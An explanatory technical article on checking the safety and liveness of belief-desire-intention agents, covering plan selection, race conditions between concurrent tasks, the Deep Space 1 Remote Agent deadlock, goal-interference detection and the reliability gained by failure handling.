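# Assuring the safety of belief-desire-intention agents before deployment

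## What is a BDI agent, and what must be shown before it is deployed?

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that keeps an explicit record of what it treats as true, responds to events by choosing from a library of plans written by its programmers, and carries out those it chooses. The mental terms are names for data structures. A belief is an entry in a store of facts, and an intention is a partly completed procedure.

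BDI agents suit jobs in which a machine must keep acting while its surroundings change. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a wheeled rover that patrols a nuclear waste store under the direction of a BDI agent, taking radiation readings and keeping its distance from the drums. *Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2022) covers drones that patrol an area, sample dust after volcanic eruptions and retrieve objects. A bad decision in either job has physical consequences, and the agent makes its decisions on the spot, from beliefs that nobody could list in full beforehand. Developers therefore need to establish what the machine will and will not do before deploying it.

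### Where the design comes from

The BDI scheme began in philosophy with Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, which treated intentions as elements of partial plans that organise what a person does over time. He and two computer scientists, Israel and Pollack, then applied the idea to machines in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). Because deliberation takes time, and the world can change in the meantime and undermine the assumptions behind it, they proposed that agents commit to plans. Someone who plans to attend a meeting, for example, works out how to get there and ignores options that would make her miss it, but doesn't keep reconsidering whether to go. They also saw that an agent must reconsider often enough to notice when its plan no longer fits the circumstances, but not at every surprise, or it gains nothing from having plans.

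Georgeff and Lansky (1987) built the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), described in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, and ran it on Flakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI International, in the role of an astronaut's assistant on a space station. In one scenario, the robot is going to fetch a wrench when it detects a malfunction light for one of the station's jets. It interrupts the errand, deals with the fault, and then goes back for the wrench. PRS could change course because it drew on stored procedures and filled in the details as it went, whereas most planners of the time worked out an entire course of action before moving.

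Many languages followed PRS. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) describes AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao published in 1996, as PRS stripped to its essentials. Programming platforms such as Jason extend AgentSpeak for practical use. CAN, the Conceptual Agent Notation, dates from 2002 and adds concurrency, recovery from failure and goals stated as conditions to AgentSpeak. It leaves out implementation details, which makes it a good language for stating exactly what an agent may do next. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) treats BDI logic as a separate tradition from BDI philosophy and BDI programming. Safety work draws on the logic, but it has to show that the program is safe.

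### One turn of the cycle

A BDI program has four working parts. The belief base holds what the agent currently takes to be true, which may be wrong. Events are the new goals, sub-goals that arise partway through a plan, and changes of belief that the agent must respond to. The plan library holds the agent's plans. The intentions are the plans it has committed to and partly executed. Because one plan can call another, Bordini and colleagues represent an intention as a stack, with the plan now running on top. Most implementations have no separate part for desires, because a new goal arrives as an event.

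*On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) illustrates the parts of a BDI agent with one that has three ways of going home.

| Plan | Triggering event | Context condition | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (train) | go home | a train is imminent | walk to the station; check that the train is on time; catch it; walk home |
| B (bicycle) | go home | it is not raining and the agent has a bicycle | cycle home |
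| C (bus) | go home | true, so always satisfied | walk to the bus stop; check that buses are running; catch one; walk home |

Suppose the agent believes that a train is imminent, that it is raining and that it has a bicycle. The cycle then runs as follows.

1. The event "go home" arrives, from outside or from a plan already under way.
2. The interpreter collects the relevant plans, those whose trigger matches the event. All three match.
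3. It evaluates their context conditions against the belief base, which leaves the applicable plans. Rain rules out the bicycle, so A and C remain. Had nothing remained, the event would have failed, and with it any plan that had posted it.
4. It selects one applicable plan, say A, and adopts it as an intention. Platforms differ in how they choose, and Winikoff and Cranefield make no assumption about it.
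5. It executes one step of one intention: the agent walks to the station. Then the cycle starts again, with fresh perceptions and perhaps with a step of some quite different intention.

At the station the agent finds that trains are delayed. Step 2 of Plan A fails, so Plan A fails, and the interpreter looks for an applicable plan that it has not tried. It is still raining, so the agent chooses the bus. If the buses are on strike and the rain has stopped by then, the agent can cycle home, even though the cycling plan was not applicable when Plan A failed.

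Even this toy example can go wrong. A context condition tests the agent's beliefs, so an agent whose rain sensor fails to detect a downpour will set off by bicycle anyway. The interpreter also tests the condition only when it selects the plan. If rain starts halfway through the trip, nothing in the reasoning cycle makes the agent get off the bicycle unless the programmer has written code for that case.

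A third trap comes from the design's main advantage. The code that posts the goal "go home" doesn't list ways to achieve it, so a programmer can add a fourth plan without changing anything else. Winikoff and Cranefield count this as a key reason BDI programming is flexible. But the new plan then becomes a candidate wherever the goal comes up, including places the programmer never considered. Bordini and colleagues make a similar complaint, that the right way to pursue a sub-goal often depends on which larger goal it serves, and that an ordinary plan library is a flat collection with nowhere to record this.

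### Writing plans down exactly

A plan in CAN has the form

e : φ ← P

where e is the triggering event, φ the context condition and P the body. The bicycle plan becomes

go_home : ¬raining ∧ have_bicycle ← cycle_home

with ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". Bodies consist of a small number of constructs.

| Construct | Reading |
|---|---|
| act | perform an action, provided the agent believes its precondition |
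| ?φ | go on only if φ follows from the belief base |
| +b, −b | add the belief b, or delete it |
| e | post a sub-event, and run a plan for it at this point |
| P₁ ; P₂ | do P₁, then P₂ |
| P₁ ‖ P₂ | do both, with their steps interleaved in any order |
| P₁ ▷ P₂ | do P₁, and keep P₂ as a backup in case it fails |
| goal(φₛ, P, φ_f) | bring about φₛ by means of P, retrying until φₛ holds, and fail if φ_f does |

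The interpreter, not the programmer, creates the backup form when it selects a plan. It puts the chosen plan's body on the left and the unused plans on the right, so an agent that has picked the train is executing "body of A ▷ {B, C}".

An action has a precondition and two sets of beliefs, φ⁺ to add and φ⁻ to delete. When the action executes, the agent removes φ⁻ from its belief base B and then adds φ⁺, giving (B \ φ⁻) ∪ φ⁺. In an example from Archibald and colleagues, an agent arranging a trip to a conference has an action "start car", which requires the belief that the car works and adds the belief that the engine is on. The rule updates only the belief base and does not cover whether the engine is actually running.

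The state of an agent consists of the external events still waiting, the belief base, and the set of intentions. Three rules change this state. The first turns a waiting event into an intention, the second advances one intention by one step, and the third removes an intention that cannot advance. Often several transitions are possible at once, and the rules don't determine which comes next. The program's transition system is a graph with a node for every state the agent can reach and an arrow for every permitted transition, and a run is a path through this graph.

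### The goal-plan tree

There is a more compact picture of the same program, which leaves out the beliefs and keeps only the choices.

```
                        go home
                  (any ONE plan will do)
          ┌────────────────┼─────────────────┐
       Plan A            Plan B            Plan C
   train imminent     not raining,         always
                      have bicycle
   (ALL steps)        (ALL steps)        (ALL steps)
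          │                │                 │
   walk to station     cycle home     walk to bus stop
   check the train                    check the buses
   catch the train                    catch the bus
   walk home                          walk home
```

In a goal-plan tree, a goal needs only one of its plans to succeed, but a plan needs all of its steps and subgoals to succeed. When a step fails, its plan fails too, and the failure moves up the tree until it reaches a goal that has another applicable plan to try.

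Here every step is an action, so the tree is shallow. In larger programs, a step is often a goal with its own plans. For example, one of the conference agent's two ways to travel is to book a flight, get on board, and go on to the venue after landing. "Get on board" is a sub-goal, and its plan is to go to the airport and fly. Goals and plans can alternate like this to whatever depth the programmer chooses.

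The tree does not show which branches the agent can take, because that depends on its beliefs when it reaches them. Archibald and colleagues point out that the interpreter never builds the full tree in memory and creates branches only as it executes an intention.

### Success is not correctness

In a BDI interpreter, an execution succeeds if the plan runs to the end or the agent achieves the goal at the top of the tree. This does not guarantee good behaviour. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic controller agent that achieves a goal by setting every signal at an intersection to green. The execution is successful because every step worked, even though cars are now entering the junction from all sides.

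Conversely, their other controller should fail at its goal of routing cars from one point to another when an accident has blocked a key bridge between the two.

So an agent's correctness has to be judged against a specification written separately from its program. For example, nothing in the go-home tree rules out cycling through a storm. If the agent must not do that, someone has to say so in the specification, precisely enough that it can be checked.

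### "Never" and "eventually"

Most specifications consist of safety properties and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the signals are never all green at once or that the rover never comes closer to a drum than its permitted distance. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the agent getting home or the rover visiting every waypoint.

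Safety and liveness properties take different evidence to refute. A single recording of an all-green junction permanently refutes the safety property. No recording can refute "the agent eventually gets home", because an agent that has wandered for an hour may still arrive in the next minute. An observer can refute a liveness property only by showing that the agent has stopped permanently or will go round in circles forever.

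A specification needs both kinds of property, because a controller that keeps every light red satisfies "never all green" but never lets any traffic through.

Logicians write such statements with temporal operators, five of which are enough here.

| Operator | Reading |
|---|---|
| A | on every run from this state |
| E | on at least one run from this state |
| G | at every state along the run |
| F | at some state along the run, now or later |
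| X | at the next state along the run |

The letters can be combined. A[G ¬all_green] means that the lights are never all green on any run, and A[F at_home] means that every run eventually reaches a state in which the agent is at home. E[F all_green] means that at least one run reaches a state in which all the lights are green. A[G ¬all_green] is false exactly when E[F all_green] is true, so anyone who finds that A[G ¬all_green] is false can point to a particular run that reaches such a state and study how the agent got there.

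Nesting G and F expresses "again and again". Archibald and colleagues checked a formula of the form A[G F p] for their patrolling drone, where p marks a state in which the drone is pursuing its patrol goal. The formula holds, so the drone pursues that goal infinitely often on every run. For the retrieval drone they used A[F(p ∧ X q)], where p means "the intention has completed successfully" and q means "the intention has gone". The X requires the intention to be gone in the state immediately after it succeeds. The formula checks for success as well as removal because CAN removes finished intentions and hopeless ones by the same rule, so an intention's disappearance does not show that it succeeded.

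### What the developer has to state

There are three main ways to check a property. Testing runs the program on chosen cases and compares its behavior with the specification. Model checking automatically searches a transition system to decide whether the property holds on every run. Theorem proving derives the property by logical steps from the rules of the language and the text of the program, and it can cover infinitely many states at once. In the strictest form of theorem proving, a computer checks each step.

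Whichever of them a developer uses, the statement "we verified the agent" is almost worthless unless the developer also explains what the claim is, which program it concerns, and what was assumed.

Luckcuck and colleagues give as a typical property of a BDI program that the agent will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". This property concerns only the agent's beliefs, so a rover with a bad map can satisfy it while in the wrong place. Similarly, the nuclear inspector in their example wants to know whether the rover's agent will ever *choose* to break a safety rule, which is a narrower question than whether the rover will ever end up too close to a drum. Checking the agent can settle the narrower question, but the wider one also depends on the sensors, the software that turns their readings into beliefs, and the motors.

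A BDI agent exists in several versions, so it is not obvious which program to check. The versions include the plan library as its author wrote it, the formal rules of the language, and the interpreter that executes the plans. Luckcuck and colleagues favour checking the code that will run in operation. Archibald and colleagues object that this establishes how the system will operate, which may differ from how it *should* operate by the rules of its own language, so they check a model of the rules. Both arguments have merit, and a result from one approach does not automatically hold for the other.

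A sound proof can most easily mislead through its assumptions. Archibald and colleagues do not model the environment explicitly. They assume that all external events are waiting when the agent starts, that no plan calls itself, and that if the agent believes an action's precondition, the action executes with exactly the listed effects on the agent's beliefs. Winikoff and Cranefield let any action fail at any time for any reason. If the go-home agent believes the precondition of "catch the bus", it catches the bus under the first set of assumptions, but under the second the bus may break down. A flawless proof from the first set that the agent always gets home could therefore have a conclusion that is false under the second. Only someone who knows the buses can judge which set fits the case.

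Liveness claims also depend on an assumption about scheduling that is easy to overlook. The CAN rules allow any intention to take the next step. If one task can go on for ever, another may never get a turn, and so may never finish. A developer who claims liveness must therefore show that the actual scheduler prevents this.

All of this is harder to show for a BDI agent than for a program that follows one plan from beginning to end, mostly because of three features. First, a BDI agent pursues several intentions at once, so a step of one task can fall between two steps of another and undo a condition that the other task relies on. Second, when a plan fails, the agent tries another, which has to start from whatever situation the failed plan left behind. Third, the agent mixes declarative goals, which are conditions to bring about, with procedural goals, which are only events that trigger steps,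 so it can finish all the steps without the intended condition ever coming true.

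## How can an agent's concurrent tasks defeat one another?

A CAN agent can have two concurrent tasks in two ways. A programmer can write P₁ ‖ P₂ in the body of one plan, which puts both tasks in a single intention. Or two events can arrive separately, and the agent turns each into a separate intention. Either way, the agent takes one step at a time, from one task or the other. An interleaving is any order in which it could take all the steps.

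CAN has three rules for ‖, its concurrency operator. Two let the agent take a step in the left or right branch whenever that branch can take one, and the third finishes the pair when both branches have finished. Separate intentions follow the general rule for advancing an intention. None of these rules determines which task goes next, so the agent may finish one task before starting the other or interleave their steps, and the order may differ between runs. Both tasks read and write the same belief base, so a step of one can make a condition of the other false.

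A plan containing P₁ ‖ P₂ needs both branches to succeed, and in Archibald and colleagues' model of the CAN rules, the pair fails as soon as either branch does. If the tasks are separate intentions instead, the agent may carry on with one after the other fails.

### A drone that runs out of storage

The sampling drone in their study has two jobs after a volcanic eruption, analysing dust and taking photographs. The first version of its program puts both jobs in one plan:

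```
e_init  : true                     ←  e_dust ‖ e_photo
e_dust  : ram_free ∧ storage_free  ←  collect_dust ; analyse ; send_back
e_photo : ram_free ∧ storage_free  ←  focus_camera ; save_shots ; zip_shots
```

The dust sensors need fast memory, and the analysis writes its results to storage, where they stay until the drone sends them back. The photographs also need storage, so the drone has to execute "send back" before "save shots", but the program doesn't enforce this order.

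Six actions, three from each task, have 20 possible interleavings. For "send back" to come before "save shots", all three dust actions must precede the last two photography actions. Only "focus camera" is free to move, and it has four places to go:

```
focus    collect  analyse  send     save   zip
collect  focus    analyse  send     save   zip
collect  analyse  focus    send     save   zip
collect  analyse  send     focus    save   zip
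```

The other 16 orders break the constraint. Both counts leave out the steps in which the agent selects its plans. The interleavings need not be equally likely, so the drone won't necessarily fail 16 times in 20. If the agent tossed a fair coin before each step to decide which task to advance, it would meet the constraint in 5 runs out of 16. A real interpreter follows some policy for choosing the next task, and may meet the constraint every time or never.

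Archibald and colleagues checked whether the drone completes both tasks on every run. It does not, and the model checker confirmed that on at least one run the intention fails and the agent then removes it. This fault is a race condition, meaning that it appears under some interleavings of the tasks but not others.

The harm from the race depends on how the interpreter handles a step that cannot run yet. In the drone model, if the drone tries to save its photos without free storage, the photography branch fails and the dust branch fails too. An interpreter that let the blocked branch wait would turn some of these failures into delays, but two tasks could end up waiting for each other.

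### How fast the orders multiply

With two tasks of l steps each, an interleaving is a choice of which l of the 2l positions go to the first task. The number of interleavings is therefore

(2l)! / (l! l!)

For l = 3 this gives 720 / (6 × 6) = 20, and for l = 10 it gives 184,756. The number of orders also grows with the number of tasks. A third task of three steps would raise the drone's 20 orders to 1,680.

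The formula also gives too few orders for the drone if l counts only actions. When two events arrive separately, CAN takes three steps for each before the first action: it adopts the event as an intention, fetches the relevant plans and chooses one. Each task then has six steps, and the two tasks can interleave in 924 orders, even without counting the steps that clear away a finished intention.

### Why the context condition gives no protection

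Both of the drone's plans have the context condition "ram free and storage free", but this condition does not prevent the problem.

1. The agent believes that memory and storage are free, so it selects the dust plan.
2. It selects the photography plan. No action has run yet, so the same beliefs still satisfy the condition.
3. It collects the dust and analyses it. The results now occupy the storage.
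4. It focuses the camera and moves on to saving the shots, on the strength of a condition that stopped being true at step 3.

The agent checked the condition at one moment and relied on it at another. The go-home agent that gets caught in the rain on its bicycle has the same problem, except that here the agent itself, not the weather, makes the condition false. Someone reviewing either plan alone would find nothing wrong with it.

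The outcome of step 4 depends on the action's precondition. If "save shots" requires free storage, the agent at least detects that it cannot proceed. But a programmer might well have left that precondition out, assuming that the plan's context condition already covers it. The agent then executes the action and updates its beliefs as though the pictures were safe. This is worse than a failure, because the agent has no reason to try anything else.

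A partial remedy is to let a plan contain reactions to changes that occur while it runs, as the language of Bordini and colleagues does. When the agent perceives a change, the interpreter searches every current intention for a reaction to it and puts that reaction's steps ahead of the intention's remaining ones. A photography plan could then pause when the agent perceives that the storage is full. However, the programmer has to foresee the change, and a single percept can insert steps into several intentions in the same cycle, which creates further interleavings to consider.

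### Which task failed?

The second version of the drone's program drops the opening plan. The dust and photography events arrive separately, and the agent forms two intentions. It would be useful to check whether, say, photography always completes, but CAN has no direct way to do this because a state contains a set of unnamed, partly executed programs. Checking for success followed by removal works for a single intention but not for two, because the checker can detect that one program has disappeared without identifying which one. Archibald and colleagues built the transition system for this version, which was larger than the first version's, but could not check the property on it.

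The agent also discards each event after adopting it, so it keeps no record of which event led to which intention. This matters for safety because a drone that drops the task of returning to base may fall on someone, whereas dropping a photography task wastes part of a flight.

A developer can get around the problem by ending each intention with a step that occurs nowhere else and watching for that step. The developer can also have actions add distinctive beliefs, such as "photos done", but must then know beforehand which actions the agent will execute when a task succeeds and which when it fails. Archibald and colleagues would prefer to give every intention an identifier, replacing P in the agent's state by ⟨identifier, P⟩. This change is easy, but it has to be made in the language itself, so an individual programmer can't make it.

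### Who chooses the order in practice

The CAN rules leave the order open, but a running platform has to choose one. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2024), in *On the External Concurrency of Current BDI Frameworks for MAS*, distinguish two sides of that choice. One is internal concurrency, the way a single agent's activities interleave. Under the common one-step-per-cycle design, tasks alternate but never overlap. Other designs run sensing, deliberation and action in parallel, so two actions can happen at once.

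External concurrency is the way a platform maps whole agents onto threads, the sequences of instructions that an operating system runs side by side. If every agent has its own thread, the operating system determines which agent acts next, so a group of agents can behave unpredictably even if each is predictable alone.

Baiardi and colleagues read the source code of seven platforms and wrote a small test program in which two agents exchange messages and report which threads they are running on. The program ran on only four of the platforms, and the researchers note that even repeated runs may not reveal everything a platform can do. They also sent their findings to the platforms' maintainers, most of whom replied and confirmed them.

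| Platform | Usual arrangement | Can the developer change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | agents share a pool of threads | yes |
| GOAL | one thread per agent | no, though an option makes the threads take turns |
| Jadex | agents share a pool of threads | yes |
| JaKtA | all agents on one thread | yes |
| Jason | one thread per agent | yes |
| Phidias | one thread per agent | no |
| SPADE-BDI | all agents on one event loop | not through any documented setting |

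An event loop is a single thread that takes jobs from a queue in order. Baiardi and colleagues illustrate its effect with two tasks of three steps each, the same size as the drone's problem. Independent threads allow all 20 interleavings. On an event loop, each task puts its next step at the back of the queue after finishing the previous one, so the steps alternate and only two interleavings are possible.

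Suppose dust sensing and photography ran as two agents sharing the drone's storage. Both alternating orders reach "save shots" before "send back", so the drone would fail every time on an event loop, but it would always succeed with a scheduler that always finished the dust task first. Removing the randomness makes the behaviour repeatable, which helps greatly in finding a fault, but the fault can appear only if one of the remaining orders triggers it.

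Their main recommendation is that developers should write agents without regard to threads and choose the concurrency model later. This is sensible engineering, but it is safe only if the agents behave properly under every order of execution that the new model allows. A proof that covers all interleavings still holds after the change, but good test results under the old model may not carry over. Simulators raise the same difficulty. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, ran the same drone program while varying how much of the reasoning cycle the simulator treated as one indivisible event, and found that a poor choice could give misleading results.

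### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

The best documented case of such a fault in the field comes from Deep Space 1, a spacecraft that NASA launched in October 1998 to test new technology. This included the Remote Agent, a program that controlled the craft from high-level goals. The Remote Agent generated its plans on board instead of choosing them from a library, so it was not a BDI program. But its Executive, the component that carried out the plans, worked much like a BDI interpreter. It ran several tasks at once, broke them into smaller tasks as it went, and tried to recover from failures.

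*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes a check of part of the Executive in the spring of 1997, two years before it flew. A task that depended on a condition aboard the spacecraft, such as the camera being on, first locked that condition in a table so that no other task could try to undo it. A background process called the daemon woke up whenever the table or the record of the spacecraft's state changed, and compared the two.

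The team spent about 12 person-weeks turning about 3,000 lines of Lisp into a 500-line model by hand. They then used the SPIN model checker to test two requirements. Every task had to release its locks before ending, and if a locked condition broke, every task relying on it had to stop. SPIN found five errors, four of them caused by processes interleaving in unexpected ways. The Executive's programmers said they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

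One of the errors was in the daemon.

1. The daemon finishes its comparison and looks at a counter to see whether anything has changed in the meantime. Nothing has, so it decides to go to sleep.
2. Before it does, a condition breaks and the system sends the wake-up signal.
3. The daemon, which is still awake, misses the signal. Then it goes to sleep, with the broken condition unnoticed.

Like the drone, the daemon acts on the result of a check after that result has gone out of date. Havelund and colleagues proposed putting both the counter check and the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler may not interrupt, so that nothing could happen between them.

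The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of 17 May 1999. About 20 hours later, engineers noticed that it had failed to order the ion engine to stop thrusting. According to Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, in *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report*, the cause was a missing critical section in the code that executed plans. One thread checked for new events, found none and went to sleep, but an event had arrived between the check and the sleep. The thread that produced those events was waiting for a signal from the sleeping thread, so the two were deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The craft was in no danger, and a single command could have switched the experiment off.

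The flaw had the same form as the daemon's but was in a different part of the Executive. The 1997 check missed it because the programmers wrote that code after the check had ended. The check was a trial of the method and was never meant to cover the whole program. Testing missed the flaw because it took very precise timing to trigger, and the tests did not control the scheduling, which varies with such things as the operating system and whatever else is running. The fault never appeared in over 300 hours of system-level tests on the flight testbed, or in thousands of runs on various ground machines.

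After the failure, Havelund's group asked for the source code without being told where the fault was. Some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others modelled those lines and found the deadlock over a weekend. Members of both teams had recognised the pattern from 1997, so the result is better evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion than that it would have led them to an unfamiliar fault.

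The engineers also wrote a patch, but the mission's managers chose not to send it because they thought it had had too little testing and the fault was unlikely to recur. The Remote Agent instead flew a new six-hour scenario that Friday with the flaw still in place and a contingency procedure ready, and met its remaining objectives. The project had been similarly cautious about repairs for months. Any change to tested software required new tests, and the review board had rejected six of the last ten changes proposed. A race condition found late may therefore stay in the software even when the engineers know how to fix it.

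### Keeping tasks apart, and what it costs

Some BDI languages have a counterpart to the critical section. In Jason, for example, a programmer can mark a plan as atomic, and once the agent starts it, the interpreter runs no other intention until it is finished. This makes the agent less responsive. A drone in the middle of an atomic sensing plan won't deal with a low battery until the sensing is done. Marking plans as atomic also doesn't ensure that they run in the right order. If both of the drone's plans were atomic, only two orders would remain, and the one with photography first would still break the constraint, presumably because nothing in the photography plan clears the pictures out of storage.

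The programmer can instead write the order into the plan:

(e_dust ‖ focus_camera) ; save_shots ; zip_shots

This allows exactly the four good interleavings. But it takes the photography steps out of the photography plan, so the agent can no longer choose among different ways to take pictures, and anyone who later changes one job has to know about the other. It also doesn't work when the two events arrive separately, because the tasks then have no common plan that could specify their order.

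Locks like the Remote Agent's are less drastic, since they delay only the tasks that need the same resource. But locks have to be released, and one of the errors found in 1997 occurred during release. If the daemon interrupted a task that was releasing a lock, the task ended and the lock stayed in place. The programmers had protected the rest of the code against interruptions, but not the release.

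All of these remedies depend on someone noticing the conflict first. Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003), in *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*, proposed that the agent detect conflicts itself, using summaries of what each goal needs and what it changes. The agent builds these summaries from the bottom of the goal-plan tree upwards. A plan's summary combines the summaries of its steps. In a goal's summary, a need or change is definite if all of the goal's plans involve it and potential if only some do.

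Suppose the go-home agent has also promised to lend its bicycle to a neighbour. Getting home is a definite effect of the goal "go home", but the bicycle is only a potential requirement, because the agent could take the train or the bus instead. Lending the bicycle may therefore interfere with going home. When interference is definite, the agent can delay one task until the other no longer needs the condition they conflict over. In the drone's case, if the summaries recorded that dust sensing frees the storage it uses and photography doesn't, the agent could delay "save shots" until after "send back". When interference is only potential, the agent has to choose between delaying a task, perhaps needlessly, and risking interference.

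This method depends on programmers stating the requirements and effects of every action, and the agent will miss any conflict that involves an effect they left out. The summaries can also grow exponentially with the number of goals and plans the agent has taken on. Thangarajah and Padgham (2011), in *Computationally Effective Reasoning About Goal Interactions*, returned to the question of how much computation the method needs. Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008), in *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*, avoid summaries by translating the tree into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. A token can represent a shared resource that only one task can hold at a time.

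Agent platforms had adopted little of this when Winikoff, in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, called them "surprisingly naive in their handling of interactions between goals". Widely used systems such as Jason, JACK and 2APL did not try to detect such interactions, so programmers had to prevent them.

A scheduler can also look for a good order instead of only blocking bad ones. At each cycle it chooses which intention to advance and, if the next step is a sub-goal, which plan to use. The simplest schedulers use a developer-written list of goals that the agent must not pursue together. This takes very little computation but misses every conflict that the developer didn't think of. Others use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many random continuations from the current state and favours the choices that led to good results. Since coin tosses put the drone's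 actions in a good order about a third of the time, a few dozen simulations would be ample there. In larger programs most random orders are bad, and a scheduler with little computing time can give erratic results. Machine learning has not solved this problem either. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* found growing interest in learned planning, but little work on choosing which goals an agent should commit to.

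Any scheduler that looks ahead must also make assumptions about which plans the agent will end up using. For example, if the go-home agent expects to catch the train, it can reasonably lend out its bicycle. If the train is then late and the buses are on strike, its only remaining plan requires the bicycle it has lent out.

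## What does failure handling gain, and what does it put at risk?

The go-home agent needs its bicycle only because two other plans have failed. On many BDI platforms, when a plan fails, the agent turns to one it has not yet tried. This lets it complete far more of its tasks, but it also means the agent starts some plans in situations their author did not anticipate.

### The car that will not start

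CAN expresses recovery with the construct P₁ ▷ P₂, and four rules govern it.

| Rule | When it applies | What the agent has next |
|---|---|---|
| Select | a plan for the event has a context condition that the agent believes | that plan's body ▷ the other plans |
| Step | P₁ can take a step and become P₁′ | P₁′ ▷ P₂ |
| Succeed | P₁ has finished | nothing left to do, and no backups |
| Recover | P₁ has not finished and cannot step, but P₂ can step and become P₂′ | P₂′ |

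The conference agent of Archibald and colleagues has two plans for its trip:

```
travel : own_car ∧ driving_distance        ←  start_car ; drive
travel : budget_allows ∧ flight_available  ←  book_flight ; get_on_board ; go_to_venue
```

It believes all four of these conditions. But "start car" also requires the belief that the car works, which the agent lacks.

1. The agent fetches both plans and selects the car. It now has "start_car ; drive ▷ {flight plan}".
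2. It tries to start the car. The precondition doesn't follow from the belief base, so the left side cannot step.
3. The context condition of the flight plan holds, so the agent recovers by selecting that plan. It now has "book_flight ; get_on_board ; go_to_venue ▷ { }".
4. It books the flight and continues from there.

The set of backups is empty after step 3, so if the flight plan fails too, the agent removes the intention.

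The agent failed to start the car only because it lacked a belief, so the car may work perfectly. The opposite mistake, wrongly believing that the car works, is more dangerous because the agent then records that the engine is on and never turns to the flight plan. Failure handling can respond only to failures that appear in the agent's beliefs or that the platform reports.

CAN stores each backup plan with its context condition and tests the condition when the agent needs the backup. Winikoff and Cranefield note that an interpreter could instead keep the list of plans that were applicable when the event arrived. That saves some work, but the agent may then start a plan whose condition has since become false.

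### Leaving recovery to the programmer

Jason handles failure differently, by rules that Bordini and Hübner, in *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* (2010), set out formally. When a plan for a goal fails, the interpreter posts a failure event, and the programmer may supply a plan for that event. For the go-home agent it could be

−!go_home : at_station ← walk_back_to_office ; !go_home

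where −!go_home is the failure event and !go_home posts the goal again. If the programmer has supplied no such plan, the agent drops the whole intention. It also drops the intention if the failure plan itself fails.

When a plan fails, an agent in CAN tries another plan if it has one, but an agent in Jason gives up on the goal unless the programmer has written a failure plan for it. Bordini and Hübner read a missing failure plan as the programmer's decision that the agent should never retry the goal. It could just as well be an oversight, and nothing in the program distinguishes the two. Programmers can reproduce the usual retrying in Jason with a short pattern.

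The languages 3APL and 2APL have plan-repair rules, which rewrite a failed plan under stated conditions. A repair rule could replace a cancelled flight with a train journey and keep the rest of the trip. Winikoff and Cranefield found no general way to analyse such rules, because a programmer can write almost anything in them. Their calculations of what failure handling gains therefore apply only to platforms that try the remaining plans in turn.

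### From 98% failure to under 1%

The model is a regular goal-plan tree in which each goal has three applicable plans. Each plan alternates four actions with three sub-goals, except at the bottom of the tree, where a plan is a single action. Each action fails with probability 0.05. The depth of the tree is the number of layers of goals.

At depth 2, an agent without failure handling selects one plan for the top goal and one for each of the three sub-goals. All 4 + 3 = 7 actions must succeed, so the top goal fails with probability

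1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.302

With failure handling, the calculation goes up the tree from the bottom.

1. A sub-goal fails only if all three of its one-action plans fail, which has probability 0.05³ = 0.000125.
2. A plan for the top goal succeeds if its four actions and three sub-goals all succeed. The probability is 0.95⁴ × 0.999875³ ≈ 0.8142, so the plan fails with probability 0.1858.
3. The top goal fails only if all three of its plans fail, which has probability 0.1858³ ≈ 0.0064.

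| Depth | Actions in a run with no failures | Top goal fails, without failure handling | Top goal fails, with failure handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 30% | 0.64% |
| 3 | 25 | 72% | 0.81% |
| 4 | 79 | 98% | 0.86% |

Without failure handling, each extra layer adds actions that must all succeed, so the top goal fails more often. With failure handling, the probability of failure barely rises with depth, and it levels off just below 0.9% if one continues the calculation to deeper trees. When each action fails only 1% of the time, the top goal fails in 7%, 22% and 55% of runs at the three depths without failure handling, and in 0.006% of runs at every depth with it.

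Failure handling also multiplies the number of different runs a tester would have to consider, but it is hard to find a better way to get tasks finished, at least on these assumptions.

### When the alternatives fail together

Winikoff and Cranefield assume for simplicity that actions fail independently. Nearly all of the gain at the top of the tree comes from cubing 0.1858, which is valid only if the three plans fail independently. Real alternatives can often fail for the same reason. For example, a snowstorm can stop the trains and buses and make cycling impossible.

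In the extreme case, whatever defeats one plan for a goal also defeats the other two. Retrying then achieves nothing, and the failure rate at depth 2 goes back to 30%. A milder case is a shared fault that defeats all three top-level plans in 1% of runs. The top goal then fails with probability

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0064 ≈ 0.016

which is two and a half times the original figure. Most of these failures now come from the shared fault, and a fourth plan with the same weakness would prevent none of them. A developer will therefore usually learn more by asking what the alternatives have in common than by counting them.

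The basic model also assumes that an untried plan is always applicable. Winikoff and Cranefield relaxed this assumption by adding a fixed probability that the agent finds no applicable plan each time it looks for one. The table gives the failure rate of the top goal with failure handling and an action failure rate of 5%.

| Depth | Always an applicable plan | None applicable 1% of the time | None applicable 5% of the time |
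|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64% | 2.2% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 0.81% | 2.6% | 12.8% |
| 4 | 0.86% | 2.8% | 16.5% |

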